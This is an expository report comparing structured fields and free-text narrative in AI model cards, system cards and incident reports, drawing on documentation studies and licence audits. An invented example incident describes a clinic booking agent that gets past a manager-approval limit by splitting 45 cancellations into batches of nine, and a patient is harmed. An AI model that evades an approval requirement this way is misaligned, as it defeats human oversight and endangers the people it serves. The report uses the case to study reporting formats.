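# Structured Templates and Free Text in AI Documentation and Incident Reports

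## What are structured fields and free text in AI disclosure?

Companies that build AI systems publish documents about what those systems can do, how the company tested them and where they fail. When a system harms someone, other people write documents about the harm. Both kinds of document present safety information in structured fields and free text. A structured field is a fixed slot in a form that takes one kind of answer, such as a date, a number or a choice from a list. Free text, or narrative, is prose whose content and order the writer chooses. Most documents mix the two, and there is no agreed balance between them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists the balance between structured categories and open-ended writing as an unsolved problem in AI incident reporting.

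### Model cards, system cards and incident reports

A model card is a document with set headings that describes a trained model, its intended use, its tests and its limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which is usually dated to 2019, when it was published at a conference. Trained models at the time came with very little information about how well they worked and for whom. Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to attach one or two pages under nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are things that might change the model's performance, such as the age of the people in a photograph, the camera or the lighting. Each heading comes with prompts. Under intended use, for example, the developer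 should name the main uses, the main users and the out-of-scope uses.

One of the paper's two worked examples is a card for a program that detects smiles. Its results, split by age and gender, showed that the program's "smiling" labels were wrong far more often for older men than for other groups, a difference that an overall score would have hidden.

Mitchell and colleagues hoped model cards would have a wide readership, including engineers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions. The readership has since narrowed. Google's *Model Cards*, a web page from the company where most of the paper's authors worked, describes the cards as technical artefacts for developers that regulators and ordinary users may still find useful.

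A system card is the long report that a frontier developer, a company at the leading edge of AI, publishes with a new model. Some call it a model report. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) treats the model card as one part of a system card, or as a document the system card links to, and gives OpenAI's card for GPT-5 as an example. Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes", which serve much the same purpose, and Google mostly keeps the name "model card". In each case, the developer is describing its own product.

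An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Organisations draw the line between them differently. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental body, uses "incident" only for events in which harm happened and "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to harm. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, also counts near harms as incidents, but only if something outside the system prevented the harm (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). For example, a near harm occurs when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not when the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

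*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "flaw" for any condition that lets an AI system violate a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone has been harmed yet.

Developers, organisations using the system, users, journalists and bystanders may all write incident reports, and some laws now require developers to file them. Engineers read the reports to fix faults, regulators to decide whether to step in, and researchers to count incidents.

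### From tick box to blank page

Fields and narratives differ by degree in how much they constrain the writer. The most constrained format is a closed list, where the writer can only choose from set options. Next is a number or date, which the writer supplies but cannot elaborate on. A short prompted narrative is prose that answers a set question. For example, AIAAIC, another incident repository, has a public form called *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* with the prompt "Briefly describe the incident/controversy". An open narrative has a box but no specific question, like the "Additional information" box at the end of many forms. The least constrained format is a free document, such as a system card or an email to a company's security team, where the writer also chooses the headings.

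A form can ask the same question with a blank space or a fixed list of answers. Johnson, in *Designing Forms to Support the Elicitation of Information about Incidents*, compared three forms from outside AI at around the turn of the century. One, from a British neonatal intensive care unit, asked staff what happened to the patient and left a space for the answer. Another, a Swiss web form for anaesthetists, offered five grades of outcome, from a passing abnormality that the patient never notices to death. Johnson argues that the blank space works on a single ward because the people who read the reports know the ward. National schemes receive reports from strangers in many workplaces, so they tend to use lists.

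AI forms vary at least as much. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found forms with anywhere from 7 to 53 fields. The OECD framework has 29 criteria and fixes an answer format for each. Eighteen take only ticks or choices from a list, one takes a date, and ten accept open text. Five of the tick boxes also open a short answer with a character limit. Five of the seven mandatory criteria accept open text, compared with five of the 22 optional ones. Perset and colleagues argue that predefined answers make reports consistent and comparable, but their mandatory criteria still include a title and a description in the reporter's own words.

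A template is a fixed set of headings or fields that every report of a kind should fill. People often call model cards structured because they follow a template, which fixes the questions but leaves most of the answers open. Under the heading "ethical considerations," for example, a developer could write two sentences or two pages. It therefore helps to distinguish whether a document has fixed questions, fixed answers, or both.

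A person or a program can also add structure after a narrative is written. Assigning the narrative to categories is called coding, and the set of categories is a taxonomy. The AI Incident Database works largely this way. Its editors keep a news article or court filing as evidence, then write their own record of the event, with a date, the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use), the harmed parties and a neutral description of about 500 characters. Annotators can then classify the incident further. In one set of questions, they answer "yes", "no" or, where a link is unclear, "maybe", and then give their own assessment of how serious the tangible harm was.

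A form can prompt people to report facts they know but would not have thought to mention. Someone coding an incident later from a newspaper article cannot recover a version number that the journalist left out. But later coding can be repeated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Narratives from that time could be recoded with a newer taxonomy, which would not be possible with only the old checkbox answers.

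Coders also disagree about how to categorize the same report. Inter-annotator agreement is how often they independently choose the same categories. Suppose two people sort 100 reports by cause and match on 80, for a raw agreement of 80%, when chance alone would have produced 50 matches. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance, is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

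### One incident, written twice

Here is an invented incident as eight fields.

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Date of first occurrence | 3 March 2026 |
| Date of detection | 6 March 2026 |
| System and version | Booking agent, version 4.1 |
| Setting | Outpatient clinic |
| Human approval required for large actions | Yes |
| Harm type | Physical |
| Number of people harmed | Unknown |
| Suspected cause | Model issue; deployment context |

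And here is the same incident as a narrative of 120 words.

> On Tuesday evening, a clinic told its booking agent to clear every scheduling conflict before morning. The clinic's rules let the agent cancel up to ten appointments at once, but larger cancellations needed a manager's approval. The agent found 45 conflicts and sent an approval request, which nobody answered because the manager had gone home. It then cancelled the appointments in five batches of nine. Nobody had expected it to split the job. The next morning, a receptionist saw gaps in the diary but assumed a recent software update had caused them. Two days later, a patient with a wound infection arrived for a check-up that the agent had cancelled. A nurse traced the cancellation, found the other 44, and switched the agent off.

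The form loses the sequence of events. It records 3 March and 6 March but not 4 March, when a receptionist saw the problem and explained it away. Another reporter might well have entered 4 March as the date of detection. Date fields in real forms can be ambiguous too. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template has an undefined "end date" field, which could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

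The form also omits the causal links. Two ticks under "suspected cause" don't show that an unanswered request at the end of the working day was involved. "Human approval required: yes" is true, but an analyst counting ticks would put this clinic among the careful ones. Worst of all, the form has no field for the fact an engineer would most want, that the agent got past a limit by dividing the job, because whoever designed the form did not foresee it.

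The narrative leaves out different information. It omits the version number, and a reader would probably not notice because nothing in the prose marks the omission. The form's "Unknown" shows that something is missing, which may prompt a reader to call and ask. The narrative also mentions only one patient, so a reader could easily assume that nobody else was harmed, when nobody has checked on the other 44. Narratives are also hard to compare. An analyst can sort 500 forms by version or setting in a minute, but somebody has to code 500 narratives before they can be sorted, and many will lack the relevant detail.

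Prompted narrative is meant to combine some of the benefits of structured fields and free text. The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose requires reporters to mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, which keeps the gaps visible. It has a box for safeguards relevant to the incident, where the clinic might well have mentioned the batches of nine. Reporters give causes twice, once in prose and once by ticking items on a list. They are also instructed to describe what the system did without explaining why, so the clinic's story would have to be split, with the events in one box and the manager's absence in another. Sidhu and colleagues still caution that open questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows.

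The example makes narrative look more informative than it may be in practice, because its writer knows what happened and wants to report it. A clinic worried about a lawsuit could write 120 words about its commitment to patient care without explaining what happened.

### Complete, accurate, useful

Completeness is the share of the items on a stated list that a document addresses, so it depends on the list. Scored strictly against the eight fields above, the narrative gets four, because it gives days where the form requires dates, names no version and omits how many people were harmed. A list drawn up from the narrative would include what instruction the agent had, what limit applied, why approval never came, how the cancellations went through anyway, who noticed first and what exposed the problem. The form covers one of those six items, and only in part. A study that scores both formats on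 the form's own items therefore favours the form from the start.

Accuracy is whether what a document states is true of the system or event, and it is independent of completeness. A model card for the booking agent could have all nine headings filled and still be false if, under metrics, it reported a test that nobody ran, such as one on 10,000 bookings in which the agent never made a large cancellation without approval. If the developer replaced the invented test with "we use standard industry metrics", wrote "performance may vary" under caveats, and filled in the rest of the card just as vaguely, every heading would still have an answer and every statement might be true, but the card would not help a clinic manager decide whether to let the agent work overnight.

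That second card fails on usefulness, which is whether a document helps a particular reader decide or do something. It is also an example of box-ticking, which means filling a field so that it counts as answered without giving a reader usable information. A paragraph of boilerplate under a heading can be box-ticking just as a form entry can. Thin answers are not always cynical. In the smile detector's card, the ethical considerations section has two short sentences, which state that the faces belong to celebrities and that no one inferred new information about them. The paper's prompts for that section also cover effects on human life, mitigations, risks and harms, and fraught uses. A checker who asked only whether the section contained text would pass the card.

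Anyone can measure a document's completeness by checking it against a list, but accuracy is harder to check because the evidence usually sits inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information about AI systems rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. They propose outside auditors with access to non-public material, but worry that auditing could itself become a "checkbox exercise". Mitchell and colleagues had already written that a model card's accuracy and usefulness depend on the integrity of the people who make it. They doubted that standardisation could, at least in the near term, go far enough to prevent misleading results.

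Choosing between the formats raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is which format elicits more safety-relevant information. Researchers would test this by having people report the same events in both formats and counting the details each report captures from an independently written list. The second is which format better resists box-ticking. That depends on what people write when they are busy, bored or have something to lose, so a trial with willing volunteers could miss the problem entirely. The format that does better on one question may do worse on the other. For example, free text might elicit the most information from a nurse who wants the agent fixed and the least from a company that would prefer to move on.

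Johnson could not say whether the Swiss form's techniques would improve the neonatal unit's form, or vice versa. Laboratory experiments cannot easily recreate the circumstances that lead someone to report, and an observer in a real workplace may wait a long time for an incident. Direct comparisons are rare in AI, and much of the evidence comes from medicine, drug safety and aviation.

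## How complete and accurate are model cards?

Nearly all the large studies of model cards use Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a trained model for others to download. In July 2026 it held about 2.9 million models. The publishers include big companies, university groups and hobbyists, and many of the models are adapted from someone else's.

On Hugging Face, a model card is a text file stored with the model's own files. It starts with metadata, a few structured fields for details such as the licence, the training datasets and the base model (the existing model that the publisher adapted). The rest of the card is free text. Hugging Face offers a template of headings for this text, but publishers can rename the headings, delete them or leave them empty. The metadata and the free text often cover the same facts.

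### Cards in 2022

In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) counted 55,280 models on the site in July 2022. About 60% had no card or an empty one. The researchers drew a random sample of 378 cards from the other 21,902. Two of them sorted every section under the headings that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed, and noted whether each heading had any text under it and whether the text matched the heading. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.79.

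Many of the 378 cards had headings with no text under them. A section on intended use appeared in 52.4% of cards, but in 31% of all cards that section was empty, so roughly a fifth had any text about intended use. A section on training data appeared in 57.7%, but in 30.2% of all cards it was empty, so a little over a quarter had any text about training data. The publishers probably started from a template, or from software that writes the headings automatically, and didn't fill in these sections. Almost every card had a model details section, but in 21.6% of cards the text there didn't match the heading.

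The sections "ethical considerations" and "caveats and recommendations" each appeared in one card, or 0.3% of the sample. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues give the example of a card that has neither section, for a model that writes tweets in the style of former US vice president Mike Pence.

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied a much larger sample taken a few months later. By October 2022 the site had 74,970 models. The 32,111 with cards (about 43%) accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program searched each card for keywords that signal a section. For example, any mention of CO2 counted as a section on environmental impact.

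| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The sections that cards included often had little content. Only 26.9% of evaluation sections contained text about results, and 8.1% of sections on uses covered misuse. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 consisted of standard text that model-building software had inserted. The share of cards with a training section was rising by about 0.2% a week, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections were falling.

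Liang and colleagues also ran a trial to test whether better cards change what users do. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote new cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged nearly 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, both for these models and for 92 similar ones whose cards they left alone. They estimated the effect by subtracting the change in the second group from the change in the first, which removes the effect of anything that happened to all models at once, such as a holiday.

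In the first batch (26 models), downloads rose 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the models without new cards, so the effect was about zero. In the second batch (16 models), downloads rose 29.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.6% to 47.5%, and the comparison group showed no significant change. Liang and colleagues suspect that Thanksgiving hid an effect in the first batch, and they may be right, but a result found in 16 models and not in 26 others is weak evidence. Downloads are also an odd measure of a safety document, since a card that accurately describes a model's faults might well reduce downloads.

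### Cards since 2024

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed examination of more recent cards. It covers the 500 most downloaded models for sentiment analysis, the task of labelling a text as positive, negative or neutral. Four annotators checked each card against 39 elements of Hugging Face's template, making about 78,000 judgements in total. They rated the information for each element as full, partial or absent, and the study used the majority rating.

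Most of the cards were nearly blank. Of all the cards, 99% had no information about out-of-scope uses, 96% had none about bias, risks and limitations, 85% had none about the training procedure, and 68% had none about the training data. Hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, were the best-covered training element, but 59% of the cards omitted them. For 23% of the models, a user couldn't tell which output meant "positive" because the model returned unexplained codes.

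These percentages give every model equal weight, however few people use it. Kadasi and colleagues started from 1,207 candidate models, and the top 100 accounted for over 99.99% of all downloads, so about 400 of the 500 cards belong to models that hardly anyone downloads. Cards for popular models are more complete but still have gaps. In *AI Model Cards* (April 2025), Mehraj, Cao and colleagues examined 90 cards for the most popular or trending models on four sites: 50 from Hugging Face, 20 from Kaggle and ten each from Nvidia and Google. Of these, 85 included basic details, 69 intended use, 39 training data, 38 limitations and 36 evaluation. Thirty-four mentioned some kind of risk, but only four explained what the developer had done about it.

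How much the cards contained depended a good deal on the site. Nvidia's cards were thorough and spanned more than one page. The card for its TrafficCamNet model, for example, has an overview page and a second page on bias, privacy, safety and security. Most of the Kaggle cards contained little beyond a description and instructions. Google's seven Gemini cards contained less than its three Gemma cards and departed from the template that Google's own researchers had introduced.

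The largest measurement is also the most indirect, because it scores AI bills of materials generated partly from model cards. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a product, and an AI bill of materials includes details such as a model's datasets, licence and known limits. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran a generator from OWASP, a software-security foundation, on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator fills in as many fields as it can from a model's card, metadata and files, then scores the result out of 100. A category's score is its weight multiplied by the share of its fields that have an entry.

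| Category | Weight | Average share filled | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Model-card documentation | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |

The points add up to 57. A penalty for missing important fields lowers the average to 54.31, and scores ranged only from 46.60 to 68.70. This average overstates how well the models are documented, because every model starts with 20 points for required fields that describe the form, such as the name of the file format and the serial number of the bill itself. Documentation of the model's behaviour and training falls mostly in the last row, at 19.51%. Within that row, 39.35% of the bills listed a dataset, 16.74% listed technical limitations and 9.76% included an assessment of safety risks.

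### What counts as present

Each of these studies has its own rule for deciding that a card contains something.

| Study | Cards and date | An item counts if | Limitations or risks | Training information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | 378, July 2022 | a reader finds a section that fits the heading | 0.3% (ethics; caveats) | 57.7%, about half of them empty |
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111, October 2022 | a keyword appears | 17.4% | 74.3% |
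| Kadasi and colleagues | 500, August 2024 | most of four readers find full or partial information | at most 4% | at most 32% |
| Mehraj and colleagues | 90, April 2025 | a reader finds it anywhere in the card | 42% | 43% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940, 2026 | the generator fills the field | 16.74% | 39.35% |

The first two rows describe the same site three months apart, but their figures for what sounds like the same thing differ more than fiftyfold, at 0.3% and 17.4%. This is probably because many Hugging Face cards have a combined heading, "Intended uses & limitations", which can reasonably be classified either way. A person sorting cards under the original nine headings would file that section under intended use, while a program searching for the word "limitations" would count it as a limitations section.

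Keyword searches can also overstate how complete a card is. A card that read "we have not studied this model's limitations" would contain the right word and tell the reader almost nothing. Human readers can catch that, but they need rules too, and their scores depend on those rules. Kadasi and colleagues describe a card that named the training dataset in the opening description but had nothing under "Training Data". Their annotators marked this as partial information because the dataset was named in the wrong place, though a stricter rule would have counted the section as blank.

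Programs that look for particular headings can miss information that appears elsewhere in a model card. Mehraj and colleagues recorded where each piece of information appeared in 90 cards for popular models. None used the heading "Quantitative Analyses" from the original template, but 38 gave the results that belong there, usually under "Evaluation results", "Performance" or "Benchmarks". A search for the original heading would miss the results in all 38. Another 15 cards described the model in plain text with no heading.

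*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) found that the cards of adapted models name their base models. A program that read those cards, with no training, traced models to their origins almost as well as the best method that learns from the links between models, datasets and other items on the site. If a publisher names the base model only in the card's prose, a parser that reads only the base-model field will record it as missing, even though a person could find it in a few seconds.

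Erfan and colleagues seem to have run into this problem on a large scale. In their 97,940 bills, the fields for intended use, ethical considerations, metrics and training information are always empty. The cards can't all lack this information, because Mehraj and colleagues found intended use in 69 of 90 cards, including many popular Hugging Face cards of the kind that Erfan and colleagues covered. The generator evidently never moves intended use from the prose into the field, and Erfan and colleagues warn that its extraction rules may affect which fields appear. The 19.51% therefore reflects both the cards and the generator, and probably understates what the cards contain.

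The generator also errs in the other direction. It filled the description field in 99.99% of the bills, but only 211 of them (0.22%) had a description with more than placeholder text. Because the generator inserts the placeholders itself, they can appear without any publisher being lazy or evasive.

Because the studies apply so many different rules, comparing sections within one study is safer than comparing percentages across studies. One comparison across studies does look fairly solid because the samples are similar. Liang and colleagues found that 39% of the 100 most downloaded cards described limitations in 2022, and Mehraj and colleagues found that 42% of popular cards did in 2025. These figures show little sign of improvement over those three years.

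### Why the safety sections stay empty

In all of these studies, information about how developers built a model is more common than information about its risks. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with 26 guidelines on AI ethics. All ten covered the quality of the data and the evaluation, but hardly any covered security or privacy. Earlier researchers had singled out five of the ten for praise. The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found technical categories in over 90% of them and several safety categories in under half.

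Publishers mostly blame incomplete documentation on a lack of time. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them. Of the publishers who answered, 64.1% said that time pressure often or always keeps them from documenting a model fully. Technical complexity came next, at 38.5%, and 28.2% said there was no clear standard for what to include. Only 12.8% said that competitive concerns often or always discourage them from sharing information.

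These answers deserve some caution, because only about 7% of the 697 publishers surveyed replied, and being busy is easier to admit than withholding information from rivals. Lack of time also can't fully explain the omissions, since a busy publisher should write less about everything, but these publishers write less about risks in particular. The trial by Liang and colleagues also suggests that an experienced writer who isn't running new tests can complete a detailed card in about 40 minutes.

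A better explanation may be that some facts are already at hand and others take work to find. Anyone who has just trained a model can paste its settings from a file, but they would have to investigate to describe where it fails. This would explain why hyperparameters were the best-covered training element in the study by Kadasi and colleagues, and why software had written most of the sections on environmental impact. Testing a model properly also takes work, which would explain why evaluation was even rarer than limitations in the sample of 32,111 cards, and why 74% of the sentiment models had no information about it. A simple split between safety and technical content doesn't explain this, because evaluation is a technical subject. However, the *AI Transparency Atlas* counted evaluation metrics among the well-covered categories.

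Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that the original template is partly at fault because it introduced ethics as a vague idea at the end of the document. The vagueness may matter, since developers seem more willing to write about concrete problems than about ethics in general. Of the 90 popular cards, only 13 had a section with "ethical" or something similar in its title, but 38 discussed limitations and 34 discussed risks. The position probably matters less, because out-of-scope uses come under the second of the nine original headings and were still missing from 99% of the sentiment models' cards.

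A mandatory template was the most popular reform among the users surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues. Hugging Face has already tried something close to this with dataset cards. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues examined 321 of them and found that none omitted a top-level section, because the site enforces the standard. About two-thirds of the sections describing the data and its structure had content, compared with 17% of those on how the dataset was created and 9% of those on considerations for using it, which include bias and social impact. The fixed headings made missing information easy to spot but mostly didn't lead people to supply it. They may still have had some effect, since 9% is well above the 0.3% for ethics in the model cards, but datasets and models differ in too many ways to be sure.

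Publishers may also put information where readers don't look. Ajibode and colleagues asked publishers where they would record 20 kinds of information and users where they would expect to find them, and the answers differed significantly for 16. For example, 67.5% of publishers put training configurations in the README file, while 42.0% of users expected them in a separate configuration file. Some of the disagreement may only be about terminology, because on Hugging Face the README is the model card. Most publishers said that evaluation results go in the README, while users most often named the model card.

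More popular models tend to have better documentation. Among the 500 sentiment models, the correlation between complete information and download rank was 0.62, which is fairly strong (1 would be a perfect match). Good cards might attract users, or publishers might write better cards once their models have users. Kadasi and colleagues don't claim to know which, and the trial with 42 models doesn't show which either.

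### Are the cards true?

All of these figures measure completeness. Measuring accuracy requires comparing the card with the model, the data or the licence, or rerunning the tests. Very few researchers have done this, and none of the studies described here establishes what share of cards contain a false statement. The closest figure is for cards written by a language model. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), a jury of other models found no factual error in 54.17% of 48 such cards.

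Researchers have checked licences more than anything else. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache-2.0, lets people use, change and pass on a model as long as copies include the licence text and a copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) searched the files of 4,077 Hugging Face models whose metadata named one of three permissive licences. The licence text was missing from 95.8% of the models, and only 3.2% had both the text and a notice. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 74.2% of applications had both.

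Most of these publishers seem to have only typed a licence name such as "MIT" into a field, which takes a second. Most presumably did want to let people use their models, so the figure doesn't mean that 95.8% of the labels are wrong. But the permission and its conditions are in the licence text, so a label without it leaves a cautious user unsure of their rights.

In a second audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), Jewitt, Li and colleagues compared the licences on models with the licences on their training data. One example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model that 1,656 GitHub applications use. Its Apache-2.0 label suggests that anyone may reuse it freely and doesn't show the restrictions on its training data. Of the 21 training datasets the card declares, nine have no licence, which by default leaves all rights with their creators, and three require anything made from them to carry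 the same terms.

The audit traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. Where the dataset had no declared licence, the model had a definite one in 88.8% of chains. Where every link had a licence, the model had the same type of licence as the dataset in only 65.4% of chains. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) similarly reports at least one licence conflict in 52% of supply chains. The most common mismatch between a model and its data was an Apache-2.0 model trained on a dataset with no licence.

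These figures are not error rates. A single popular dataset can appear in thousands of chains, and a tenth of the unlicensed datasets produced 89.5% of the steps in which a model acquired a definite licence. The law is also unsettled. Developers often argue that training on copyrighted data is fair use, which US courts decide case by case, so a model with a looser licence than its data is not necessarily mislabelled. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), an earlier audit by Jewitt, Li and colleagues, found that 35.5% of steps from model to application dropped restrictive terms, but in those cases the application has the misleading label and the model's card may be accurate.

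This check works only for models whose metadata lists both a licence and training datasets. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found 188,976 models with no licence information and 128,157 with it. Only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training datasets in the metadata. Outsiders can't compare the other models' licences with their data, so a publisher who leaves the field blank can't fail the audit.

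Researchers can test claims about a model's origin by examining its weights, the numbers that training produces. Adapting a model usually changes its weights only slightly, so they stay measurably close to those of its parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples a model's weights and compares them with those of known base models. In a test on models whose makers had documented their origins, the tool identified the right parent 13 times out of 13 and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. It can't detect distillation, in which developers train a model on another's outputs, because the two models then share no weights.

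Bin Adil and Aamir point out that the base-model field is optional and that nobody verifies it. Over 60% of models on the site name no parent at all. They also recount cases in which the stated origin was wrong. In 2024, for example, the makers of Llama3-V presented it as their own project, but it proved to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. These cases came to light because someone with the right skills took an interest. The benchmark has only 15 models, chosen because their origins were already known, so it can't be used to estimate how often publishers get the field wrong. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) presents a tool for spotting models whose names don't match their architecture. The tool is up to 98% accurate at detecting one kind of mismatch, but that figure doesn't measure how many names on the site are misleading.

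Researchers have checked claims in bulk only for licences and datasets, which programs can read from the metadata fields. Nobody has done a comparable check of what the body of the card says about bias, limits or safe use. Structured fields are easier to audit, even when the entries are poor, because one program can test thousands of one-word answers against the files, while each claim in a paragraph needs its own test.

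Kadasi and colleagues compared the performance scores reported in model cards with their own test results. Few of the cards gave enough detail about the test data to repeat the original test, so the team ran the models on three public datasets of tweets, product reviews and financial news. About 60% of the cards reported no score. Of the models whose cards did, 88% did worse on the public datasets than their cards reported. They write that about 88% of model authors overstate their models' performance, but the comparison doesn't support that, because it covers only the cards with scores, and those scores were often for different data.

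A model card can accurately report a score of 0.90 on hotel reviews even if the model scores only 0.70 on tweets. A drop on unfamiliar data is normal, and it shows that the reported scores are a poor guide to how a model will do elsewhere. The team got a similar result with 1,000 Reddit comments they collected, where the average score was 0.41, compared with 0.74 in the cards. But the four people who labelled the comments often disagreed (their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.46), which limits how well any model could score.

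Many published tests are hard to rerun because the settings are often missing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found that 202 of 213 reported results for GPT-5 lacked at least one of two basic settings, and that the model's reported score on one mathematics benchmark ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% depending on who ran the test. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 42.1% of users put performance that doesn't match the claims among their top three worries about reusing a model, more than chose any other risk on the list. No large study has rerun the tests that model cards cite, so how often the scores are false is unknown.

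## What do system cards from frontier developers report and omit?

Most cards on Hugging Face contain too little information. Frontier developers' system cards can run to about a hundred pages, but their omissions are hard to notice. They follow no common template, so each company largely decides which tests to run, which results to publish and what headings to use.

In September 2026, *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gathered 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words. The system cards average about 30,700 words, whereas Mitchell and colleagues had asked for one or two pages. Anthropic's are the longest on average. OpenAI's longest, for GPT-6 Astra, has about 28,000 words, according to the team's online summary.

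### Headings that the developer chooses

Developers devote space to very different subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about one page on training and its data, about 23 on alignment (whether the model does what people intend), and about 28 on monitorability (whether people can detect misbehaviour, for instance by reading the model's written reasoning). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes 15 of its well over 90 pages to the risk that people use the model to manipulate others.

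Developers publish unflattering results in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that, when tested as an agent, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated. But no template requires Anthropic to report the same measure for its next model.

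Headings also change from one card to the next, even within a company. OpenAI put its assessment of catastrophic risks, which it calls "preparedness", in section 10 of the GPT-6 Astra card in September 2026, starting on page 71. In November it put the assessment in section 2 of the GPT-6.2 card, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's outline in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The move probably helps readers, but some other changes make results harder to follow over time. In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI merged its "harassment" and "hate" tests and renamed "violence" as "gore". The gore score fell to 0.703 from 0.867 for GPT-5.3 Instant, a statistically significant change. OpenAI explained the new names in a note under the table, but anyone searching the cards for "violence" would miss the drop.

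A model's name may not be enough to identify it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers new versions of GPT-5.6 for ChatGPT, while the coding tool Codex kept the July versions under the same names. OpenAI uses the month to distinguish them in the card. A structured field for the exact version would distinguish versions in every card.

Some omissions are easy to see because the developer explains them. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which describes a model for biology research, omits results for other subjects. OpenAI's stated reason is that the model performs about as well on them as GPT-5.5, on which it is based. Readers can disagree with that reason, but they know what is missing, whereas an unexplained omission in a 30,000-word document is much harder to spot.

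Long system cards can also hide passages included as a formality. Mowshowitz, who reviews most major system cards, writes that many things "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as one would expect, and he tries to skip them. An experienced reader may learn nothing new from those passages, even if they are accurate.

### A checklist for dangerous-capability tests

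*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for one part of a system card, the benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a scoring method. The researchers started from an earlier checklist and revised their draft after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories.

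| Category | Criteria | Example of what the developer should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would suggest that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were and what form the answers took |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the developer tested, and with which safeguards on |
| Model performance | 3 | How many times the developer ran the test, and how uncertain the score is |
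| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the test |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have led to a different conclusion |

"Elicitation" means the methods a tester uses to get a model's best performance, such as careful prompts, extra tools or more time to reason. If these methods are poor, a dangerous model can appear harmless in testing.

A developer earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum level and one point for meeting its full-credit level. For example, the minimum for the answer format criterion is to state whether the questions were multiple choice, short answer or something else. For full credit, the developer must also give any scoring details that a reader wouldn't guess and, if someone else designed the test, briefly explain any departure from the designer's recommended method.

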